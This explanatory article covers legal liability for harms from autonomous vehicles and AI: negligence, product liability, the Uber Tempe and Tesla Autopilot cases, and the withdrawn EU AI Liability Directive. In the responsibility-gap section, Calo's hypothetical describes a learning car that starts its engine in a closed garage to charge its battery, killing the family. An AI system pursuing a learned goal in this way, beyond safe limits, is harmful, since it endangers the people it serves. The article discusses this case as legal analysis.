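# Legal liability for harms caused by autonomous vehicles and other AI systems

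## The question asked in 2015 and the rules of liability

A person injured by a self-driving car usually has no contract with its owner or maker, so a claim for compensation falls under tort law, which lets an injured person claim from whoever is responsible without a contract between them. For a century, the question in most road crash claims was which driver was careless. Automated driving, in which a system does all the driving in its permitted conditions and no human supervises from the driver's seat, removes that driver. The remaining parties are the developer that built the system, the deployer that put it to use, the suppliers of parts, the owner, and the injured person, who bears the loss if nobody else does. Harm from other AI systems, such as chatbots, raises the same problem.

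AI researchers put liability on their agenda in 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research it called for in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and liability for autonomous vehicles comes first on their list of legal and ethical topics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, they write, car makers "might get not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They ask which legal framework would best realize the safety benefits of such vehicles, and whether existing "cyberlaw", the law that grew up around software and the internet, should cover AI or whether AI needs separate treatment.

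The text gives no citation for the thank-you line or the death toll. It cites one law review article, by David Vladeck of Georgetown University, for the question about frameworks. It cites Ryan Calo of the University of Washington for the question about cyberlaw and for a proposed Federal Robotics Commission.

Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, argues that the law should treat robotics as a separate field. Judge Frank Easterbrook had been sceptical of such fields, likening internet law to a "law of the horse" because ordinary law already covers selling horses, treating them and being kicked by them. Calo answers that robots combine data with the power to do physical harm, behave in ways nobody anticipated, and strike people as social beings. He argues that a technology merits its own field if it requires systematic changes in the law, and that these differences could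 require them. A lawyer for an injured pedestrian, though, would start with the old rules on carelessness and defective products rather than with cyberlaw or robotics law.

### One collision, several rules

Mrs. Arnold hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking, and Mr. Reuther's car hit her as he turned left. In *Arnold v. Reuther* (1957), she argued that he had the last chance to avoid the collision. A Louisiana appeals court found for Mr. Reuther because a human being "is not a mechanical robot" and needs a moment to react. In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) asks whether Mrs. Arnold's claim would succeed if an automated system had been driving.

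Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Reuther had taken such care, so he owed nothing. With automated driving, the person in the seat is not driving, so someone claiming negligence has to show that a company designed, tested or maintained the car carelessly.

Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. If a laser sensor on this one car fell short of the maker's own specification, Mrs. Arnold can claim a manufacturing defect and has a fairly easy case. Failure to warn, which covers missing or misleading information about a product's risks or limits, matters more to owners than to pedestrians. Mrs. Arnold's most likely claim is a design defect, a flaw in the design of every unit that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Some American courts test for this by asking what an ordinary consumer would expect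 of the car, while others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

Vladeck supposes an industry standard under which a car avoids anything it detects 12 feet away. If the sensors could detect Mrs. Arnold at 15 feet and the car still hit her, she probably wins under either test. If the standard is instead 15 feet and the sensors detected her only at 12, she needs an engineer to show that a shorter stopping distance was feasible and an economist to show that it was worth the money, and the maker will bring its own experts.

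Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expects plaintiffs to be able to argue either that a human driver could have avoided the crash or that another automated system could have. Either argument may be enough. Whether the system prevented tens of thousands of injuries elsewhere will generally be irrelevant to the case, and the people it saved have no part in the lawsuit.

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was. American law already applies it to manufacturing defects, but design claims still involve a test of reasonableness. Under a fully strict rule, Mrs. Arnold would need to prove only that the car hit her and what the injury cost.

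In most places, her own carelessness still affects how much she can collect. Under comparative fault, a court divides responsibility for an injury among the parties by percentage. If her loss is $1 million and a court finds her 40% responsible and the maker 60%, she collects $600,000. Talley's preliminary working paper *Automatorts* (2019) compares the rules in American states. California reduces the award by the victim's percentage, however high it is. In most states, a victim collects nothing once her share passes about half. A few, such as Alabama, Maryland and Virginia, keep the older rule that any carelessness by the victim defeats the claim, so she would collect nothing there.

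### Twenty thousand lawsuits

Putting a dollar figure on each death makes the arithmetic behind the 2015 line clearer. If each death costs $5 million, a figure used only for illustration, and injuries are left aside, 40,000 deaths cost drivers, their insurers and the victims' families $200 billion a year. Cutting deaths to 20,000 saves society $100 billion a year. But a product was driving in each of the remaining crashes, so if every family sues the maker and wins in full, makers owe $100 billion a year that drivers, insurers and families used to bear. That is an upper limit, because a pedestrian or another driver will be at fault for some of those deaths, and some families will fail to prove a defect.

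Makers can add their liability costs to the price of the car. A cost of $100 billion, spread over the 260 million vehicles registered in the United States, is about $385 per vehicle per year. If drivers' insurance used to pay the whole $200 billion, each owner saves $770 in premiums and pays $385 to the maker, so everyone is better off and the lawsuits do no damage. If insurance used to pay only a quarter of the loss and families bore the rest, the owner saves about $190 in premiums and pays $385, so the safer car costs more to own.

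In general, let *r* be the fraction of crash losses that automation prevents, *m* the share of the remaining losses that makers must pay, and *s* the share of the old losses that drivers' insurance paid. Overheads aside, and assuming the old premiums disappear, buyers gain when

*m*(1 − *r*) < *s*.

With deaths cut in half and makers paying for everything, insurance must previously have covered more than half of the loss.

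In practice it may well have covered less. Many drivers carry little insurance, and a car company can pay damages that a careless driver cannot. Smith's rough estimate uses real figures and assumes that every vehicle in the country drives itself, that makers pay 54% of all crash costs, including pain and lost quality of life, and that each owner saves the average liability premium of $520.

| Fall in crash costs | Makers' liability per vehicle per year | After the insurance saving |
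|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 20% | $1,600 | $1,100 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 80% | $400 | a saving of $100 |

At the 50% that Russell and colleagues imagined, owners would still pay $500 a year more, before counting the value of time freed from driving. Smith calls the 54% "essentially arbitrary" and offers the results as orders of magnitude. He writes that makers get "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", and his table shows the problem shrinking as the cars get safer, until it disappears.

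If makers recover each year's claims only from that year's new cars, the 50% case adds $15,000 to the price of a car, and buyers may not weigh that against years of cheaper insurance. Smith therefore favours subscriptions and rides charged by the mile, which also let a company adjust its price as it learns what claims cost. A company that cannot predict its claims may delay its launch or charge extra for the uncertainty.

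The fear that lawsuits would hold back vehicle automation predates self-driving cars and has been a poor predictor of what carmakers would do. A 1993 report for the Federal Highway Administration predicted that liability would deter companies from developing advanced vehicle controls unless the government limited it. Carmakers later sold driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but require human supervision, with no special exemption. By 2015 Volvo was promising to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Smith points out that this promise mostly restates existing law, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the law made such cars impossible to sell. This history does not settle whether liability slowed their development.

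### What the rules do to care and to sales

Tort law has two purposes, compensation and deterrence. Suppose a $300 sensor would prevent $500 of expected harm per car, and a second sensor, at $600, would prevent the remaining $400. Under negligence, the maker fits the first sensor because a court would call its absence unreasonable, and leaves out the second because it costs more than it saves. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so it also fits only the first sensor. In theory, both rules therefore produce the same level of care, but in practice negligence depends on a court's ability to identify the missing precaution, which is difficult when the precaution is a change to software.

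The two rules differ in who bears the last $400. Negligence leaves it with victims, while strict liability adds it to the price, so makers sell fewer cars. Textbooks usually count this in favour of strict liability, because buyers then pay for the harm their purchases do. But many people who decline to buy an automated car will go on driving themselves, and the law judges human drivers by negligence. Victims bear the losses from crashes that a careful human could not have avoided, so those losses add nothing to the price of an ordinary car. Strict liability would therefore raise the price of the automated car relative to the more dangerous ordinary one. Talley finds this effect in an economic model of mixed traffic, where strict liability with a comparative-fault defence can produce the right amount of care but still keep adoption too low. Without the defence, pedestrians also have less reason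 to look before they cross, because they are compensated in full whatever they do.

### The responsibility gap

So far somebody has always made a choice that a court could examine. Jack Balkin's reply to Calo, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), takes up the harder case, in which a system's behaviour is "emergent" and people must divide responsibility among themselves for something none of them predicted. Philosophers call the worry a responsibility gap. It runs as follows:

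1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could foresee it and had some control over its cause.
2. A system that learns may act in ways that nobody foresaw or controlled.
3. So for some harms nobody is to blame.
4. So the victims of those harms go unpaid.

Calo's example is a hybrid car whose designers let it learn how to run as efficiently as possible. In the version in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*, the software learns that the car performs best when it starts the day with a full battery. One night the owners forget to plug it in. The software starts the petrol engine in the closed garage to charge the battery, and the fumes kill the family. Calo says that in this case "something goes wrong, but there's no perpetrator."

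Nobody foresaw the sequence of events in Calo's example, but everyone knows that an engine running in a closed garage can kill. Designers who let software start an engine with nobody present could have foreseen that kind of harm, and they controlled what the software was free to try. A rule against starting the engine while the car is parked indoors would have been an inexpensive alternative design. That sounds like an ordinary design defect, so step 2 fails here. Step 2 could still hold for other accidents, and a less foreseeable kind of harm would give Calo a better example.

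The larger problem is that the move from step 3 to step 4 assumes that only the blameworthy pay. Tort law has never consistently required fault. The keeper of an escaped tiger is liable for the harm it does, however good the cage was. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a manufacturing defect even if no inspection would have caught it. Since 1986 the United States has used a tax on vaccine sales to compensate children injured by certain vaccines, without requiring proof that a manufacturer did wrong. A legislature can likewise compensate the family in the garage without finding anyone at fault.

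This reply closes only part of the gap. Calo notes that courts look for a foreseeable kind of harm even where liability is strict. US law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, that stay highly risky even with reasonable care. In 1954, a Washington court refused to hold a company liable when noise from its blasting frightened mink on a nearby farm into killing their young. The court limited strict liability to the kinds of harm expected from explosives, such as broken walls and windows. If learning systems cause enough unforeseeable kinds of harm, courts will have to loosen the foreseeability requirement or leave some victims without compensation.

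### Two early answers

Vladeck would keep existing law wherever someone can trace a crash to a human error in design, manufacture or instructions, and expects that to cover nearly all cases. The exception is a crash nobody can explain. In Vladeck's example, the designers have programmed the car to put avoiding people above almost everything else, even if that means steering into a wall. It brakes gently instead and hits Mrs. Arnold. Every part worked, and a jury might think the manoeuvre sensible, so a design claim would be hard to win.

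For such cases Vladeck proposes strict liability, with no inquiry into fault. Vladeck argues that an innocent person should not bear a loss merely because it is inexplicable, that makers can spread the cost through prices, that money spent on experts would do more good if it went to victims, and that predictable costs suit innovators better than disputes over fault. The proposal cannot rest on the cars being abnormally dangerous, since they should be safer than the ones they replace. Because the maker of the car may not have made the software or the sensors, all the firms that built it could share the liability, or the car itself could become a legal person with its own insurance.

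The proposal draws an awkward line between explained and unexplained crashes. If the records show that the car worked as designed but could not stop in time, the ordinary rules apply and Mrs. Arnold may get nothing, but if nobody can explain the crash, she is paid. Her injuries and her degree of fault are the same in both cases. Vladeck's first two reasons seem to support strict liability for both.

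The philosopher Peter Asaro, of The New School, was less sure that strict liability would be enough. The Future of Life Institute, which proposed its own model bill in 2026, supported this work early on. *AI Researcher Peter Asaro* (Kumar, 2016) records a recommended grant of $116,974 for a project that was to produce a book with advice for policy-makers. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) traces the problem to systems that behave unpredictably and act on the world, but that the law cannot hold to account. If a delivery driver has an accident on the round, the employer pays, but if it happens when the driver takes the van to visit a friend, the driver pays. When a learning system departs from its task, there is no equivalent of the driver to sue.

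Strict liability would ensure that someone has to compensate victims, but Asaro fears that a large and uncertain bill would slow useful products and leave the field to companies rich enough to bear it, at the expense of hobbyists and open-source developers. This is similar to the adoption problem, but it affects small developers rather than car buyers. Insurance could spread the risk if actuaries can estimate it, which is difficult for unpredictable systems. Asaro proposes no liability rule, but calls for a new account of agency and responsibility, to be developed in later work.

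## Driver or maker: the Uber and Tesla crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as a safety driver, paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It draws on the car's data and footage from a camera pointed at Vasquez.

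| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Relabels her an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Relabels her a bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
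| 1.5 | Relabels her an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Relabels her a bicycle, directly in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from Uber's own braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet, so the software could have stopped the car in time if it had recognised a person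 crossing at that moment.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the system waited while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the driver when the wait began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. The safety driver was the main protection against these gaps.

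Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a second phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked the video it had of its drivers at work.

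### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days on undisclosed terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). No civil court examined the software. Because Uber was testing the car rather than selling it, the family would probably have relied on negligence, and Uber could have argued for lower damages because Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood. The family could not have shown a jury the NTSB's report, because federal law bars such reports from damages suits so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays.

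The criminal case took five years. In a one-page letter that gave no reasons, county attorney Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of time.

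Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same pattern after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when news coverage blamed the operators even though the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water they were supposed to manage.

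The comparison fits Tempe only in part. Elish's operators had little real control, whereas Vasquez could have braked at any time and had several seconds to do so. The idea better explains why nobody else faced charges. The video of Vasquez looking at her lap was simple evidence against her, but to convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to connect the death to staffing decisions and braking rules that many employees had shaped. Monitoring a machine that nearly always works also makes people inattentive, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency, and Uber had taken few precautions against it.

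In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Stamp (2024) argues that Uber should have faced a charge of negligent homicide because Arizona's legislature and courts have supported such charges against companies. No court tested that argument, because prosecutors did not charge Uber and Vasquez pleaded guilty instead of going to trial.

### Judging a design by one crash or by the fleet

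Most claims over driving software will depend on whether its design was defective, which American courts decide with the consumer expectations test or the risk-utility test. The first judges a design by what consumers expect when the product is used in a way the maker intended or could foresee. The second requires that a better design was available and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Florida courts use both tests, and a Florida statute requires them to judge a product by the technology available when it was made.

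Consumer expectations are a good test for gross failures. Anyone would expect a car that has tracked an object for more than five seconds to slow down before hitting it. Consumer expectations are less useful for deciding questions such as how confident the software must be before it brakes, because ordinary people have no expectation about that. Advertising can also raise buyers' expectations and warnings can lower them, but the pedestrian may have seen neither.

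Under the risk-utility test, the injured person has to identify a better design. Tempe had an obvious one, because Uber changed the software after the crash to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of a defect, but they can accept it as proof that the repair was feasible if the maker denies this. Other design changes prevent some deaths but cause others. Suppose a more cautious braking setting would save ten pedestrians a year across a fleet but cause four deaths in rear-end collisions. The setting would save a net six lives a year, but in a trial over one of the rear-end deaths, the jury would see only that crash, and the victim's family could point to the old setting as the safer alternative.

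Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, would judge the fleet instead. The same software drives every car, so each crash is part of a shared driving record. *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geistfeld 2017) proposes federal rules that would require makers to test that record before sale and to tell buyers about the remaining risk. A maker that complied would have met its main duties on design and warnings. Makers would still be liable for malfunctions, for breaking the federal rules, and for designing cars to protect their occupants at the expense of bystanders.

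This would make liability more predictable, and it would let courts consider the lives saved elsewhere, which Smith expects judges to treat as irrelevant otherwise. But a fleet can have an excellent record and still lack an inexpensive safety improvement. If a fleet kills 50 people where human drivers would have killed 100, but a software update costing a dollar per car would have saved ten of the 50, the maker would still be liable under the risk-utility test for leaving it out. Under a fleet test it would not be liable unless regulators kept raising the standard. The proposal also suits only cars that drive themselves, because the safety record of a driver-assistance system partly reflects the person supervising it.

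### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it while his foot pressed the accelerator. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

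McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who went on to sue Tesla. They said that the car's design was defective because it lacked three things:

- a geographic limit that would have kept Autopilot off on that road;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

They also claimed failure to warn. For both claims, they argued that Tesla had sold the system as more capable than it was, so drivers would predictably look away, and the design should have allowed for that. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators had warned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that suggesting its cars could drive themselves might lead people to rely on them too much.

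In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It was the first federal verdict on a death involving Autopilot, though Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California's state courts in 2023. The jurors valued the losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Florida makes each party pay only its own percentage, so the plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's $86.43 million share from Tesla, whatever McGee paid them. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million.

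Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal.

### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, and three other trade groups make the clearest case for reversal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in July. They argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that the three missing features were not standard in the industry, and that nobody needs a warning against hunting for a phone while speeding. They add that the plaintiffs demand these features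 only of cars with driver assistance, so a maker could escape liability by leaving it out, and lives would be lost.

The claim about the industry is too broad. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a system that used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped highways. That was unusual in 2019, but a reasonable alternative design does not have to be common. Requiring driver monitoring only in cars with driver assistance is also consistent, because the assistance tempts drivers to look away.

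Tesla has a better argument on causation. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's braking. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have watched where he was going or reached for the phone anyway. The warning claim is also disputed. Drivers know it is dangerous not to watch the road, but fewer know that pressing the accelerator stops Autopilot from braking for an obstacle. Tesla replies that its warnings covered this.

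The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence for punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek them over another Autopilot crash, because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. Federal judges applying Florida law must normally follow such decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, adds that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, so the jury made no specific finding about how blameworthy Tesla was. The plaintiffs reply that Tesla knew drivers were misusing the system and kept overselling it. In October 2025 Judge Bloom also penalised Tesla for wilful violations in the case, after an outside researcher recovered crash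 data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Tesla's supporters also dispute how Judge Bloom applied Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times compensation. The judge calculated the cap from the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters calculate it from Tesla's $42.57 million share, which allows $127.71 million. They rely on a 2023 tobacco case in which Florida's supreme court used the defendant's net share of the damages, and on this point they seem to be right. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the punitive award reduced to $127.71 million if the court will not throw out the verdict. The Chamber also suggests that the US Constitution may bar punitive damages that exceed compensation.

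| Possible result | Tesla pays (million) |
|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $242.57 |
| Punitive damages cut to three times Tesla's share | $170.28 |
| Punitive damages cut to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.14 |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 |
| No liability | $0 |

As of August 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Florida Senate bill SB 1616 would have limited makers' liability for advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

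### Settling before trial

Tesla has since settled other cases before they reached a jury. In February 2023 Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez was using Autopilot on a California motorway when his Model S, travelling at about 70 mph, hit a fire engine parked across the lanes. He died, and his brother Caleb was badly injured. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the family's claim that Tesla had concealed the system's limits but let them pursue a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and held that Musk's public statements could support a claim. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla had deceived Mendoza. Tesla settled confidentially in September 2026, as it had in June in a case over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving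 system.

The Mendoza ruling shows that a buyer can also sue for fraud. Because a fraud claim concerns what Tesla told its customers, the buyer does not have to propose a better design. Such a claim would have been of little use to Benavides, who had bought nothing from Tesla.

A crash in Katy, Texas, will be harder to blame on the maker. A Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver said Autopilot was on. Her family sued both the driver and Tesla in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee had also overridden Autopilot, and the jury still gave Tesla a third of the blame, so the finding does not end the family's case. But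 a camera that checks whether the driver is watching would not obviously stop someone who presses the wrong pedal. The family may need to show that the car should have blocked acceleration into a building.

Settlements pay families sooner and spare them an appeal, but they leave courts fewer chances to set precedent. Later plaintiffs can't learn from a confidential settlement what counts as a defect. Even a jury's verdict binds only the parties, and precedent comes mainly from appeals courts. Companies also have the most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so published decisions may make their position look stronger than it is. This shortage of precedent is why so many outside groups have joined the Benavides appeal.

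### When nobody is driving

A robotaxi has no human driver to blame, whereas McGee was assigned 67% of the blame in his crash. Waymo both develops its driving system and runs the service, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out which role caused the crash. Other drivers, parts makers and the pedestrian can still share the blame. The usual claims are negligence and product liability under state law, and the company or its insurer can settle them privately, as Uber did.

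An early case, from 2018, suggested a simpler route. Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, sued General Motors after a collision with one of its self-driving test cars in San Francisco. He alleged that the car itself had driven carelessly, not that its design was defective. General Motors accepted that the car had to drive with reasonable care, denied that it had failed to, and later settled. Under this approach, a court compares the car's driving with a careful human's and may never need to examine the code. But a victim like Mrs. Arnold would still lose if a careful human could not have stopped.

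The comparison matters in a January 2026 crash, now under federal investigation, in which a Waymo hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, California. The student reported minor injuries, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. If the student sued, Waymo could argue that an attentive human driver would have hit the child too, and the student could answer that a better automated system would not have.

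Some American lawyers want to take such arguments out of the courts. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a national fund, which does not exist, that would compensate injured people without proof of fault or defect. A levy on the makers of highly automated vehicles would pay for the fund.

Under Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person, who does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The person in the driver's seat can also claim. The victim's own carelessness still reduces the payment, and the insurer can limit what it pays an owner who altered the software or skipped an update they knew was critical to safety. After paying, the insurer can recover the money from whoever was responsible, including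 the maker.

These rules have been in force since April 2021, but they cover only vehicles that the government has approved as able to drive themselves. It had approved none when Parliament passed a fuller system of authorisation in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government planned to have that system running in the second half of 2027. The insurer-first rule also applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car, so it would not have covered the crashes in Tempe or Key Largo.

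If the car does qualify, the victim's payment under the rule does not depend on settling who was at fault. An insurer that wants to recover its money from the maker must still prove what went wrong in the software, though it can bear the expense and delay better than an injured pedestrian can.

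## Proving the cause: the EU's withdrawn directive and its new product law

An injured person who sues a carmaker directly, like an insurer trying to recover what it paid out, must prove fault or a defect, the damage, and a causal link between them. This is often hard because the developer usually holds most of the evidence, such as training data, test results and logs. Even someone with a complete copy of the model may be unable to tell why it produced a particular output.

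The public knows how Uber's software kept relabelling Elaine Herzberg because federal investigators had the car's data. American claimants can at least demand an opponent's documents before trial, but some European countries have traditionally allowed this only within narrow limits. Trade secrets are another obstacle to getting evidence. Cristina Frattone's *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) cites a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a company's credit-scoring formula.

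AI also adds a step to the causal chain. Suppose a developer carelessly trains a hiring system on poor data, and the system gives a well-qualified applicant a low score. To win damages from the developer, the applicant must show that the bad data lowered her score and that the employer rejected her because of the score. The employer's emails might show the second, but to show the first she would need access to the system and an expert to test it.

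### The AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to ease that burden. Its AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault, while a companion proposal revised the strict liability rules for defective products. Both were directives, which each member state implements through its own laws. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the AI rules would have let individuals and companies claim against developers and deployers for any damage that national law compensates, including loss of privacy.

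In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's history of the proposal. The Commission's more modest proposal kept fault as the basis of liability and would have changed only how claimants could prove their case.

Under the articles in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, a court could order a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. The AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, defines high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. People could seek an order before suing, but only if the company had refused a direct request and they had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed the order,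 the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care at issue unless it proved otherwise (a rebuttable presumption).

A further rebuttable presumption linked the defendant's fault to the AI system's output. It applied under three conditions:

1. The claimant proved that the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, or the court presumed this after a failure to disclose.
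2. The circumstances made it reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output.
3. The claimant proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

The applicant would no longer have had to prove that the bad data lowered her score, only that the data was reasonably likely to have influenced the score. She would still have had to prove the carelessness and the loss of the job. Further rules depended on the system and the defendant.

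| Claim | Further rule |
|---|---|
| Against the developer of a high-risk system | The claimant had to show a breach of specific AI Act duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action |
| Against the deployer of a high-risk system | It was enough to prove that the deployer had ignored the instructions for using or monitoring the system, or had fed it irrelevant data |
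| Over a system that was not high-risk | The presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove |
| Against someone using AI privately | The presumption applied only if that person had interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so |

In high-risk cases, the presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link, which gave companies a reason to disclose evidence.

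The weakest part of the proposal was its treatment of fault. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, points out in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that the proposal left national law to define fault. When an opaque medical AI system harms a patient, it may be unclear whether anyone was careless, and a presumption about causation does not help a claimant who cannot show fault. Duffourc expects national courts to adapt their own rules and thinks this may work better than EU harmonisation. It would also take many lawsuits, which victims would have to bring without the help the directive would have given them.

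### Why the Commission withdrew it

Lawmakers suspended work on the proposal until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. The Parliament's legal affairs committee expected to vote in January 2026. But on 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would consider a new proposal or another approach. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, a post on EAPIL's private international law blog.

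Some evidence supports the Commission's official reason, which was that it expected negotiations to deadlock, though they had not yet done so. In the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, the proposal had reached only preliminary discussions. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. But Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had wanted to keep working on it, and some governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) resisted the withdrawal.

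Commissioners have also publicly given other reasons for the withdrawal. In *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, Cynthia Kroet reported that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the directive would have led member states to "apply the rules in different ways". Kroet also describes the decision as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 another commissioner, Jozef Síkela, blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and pointed to the AI Act and the new product law, which already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

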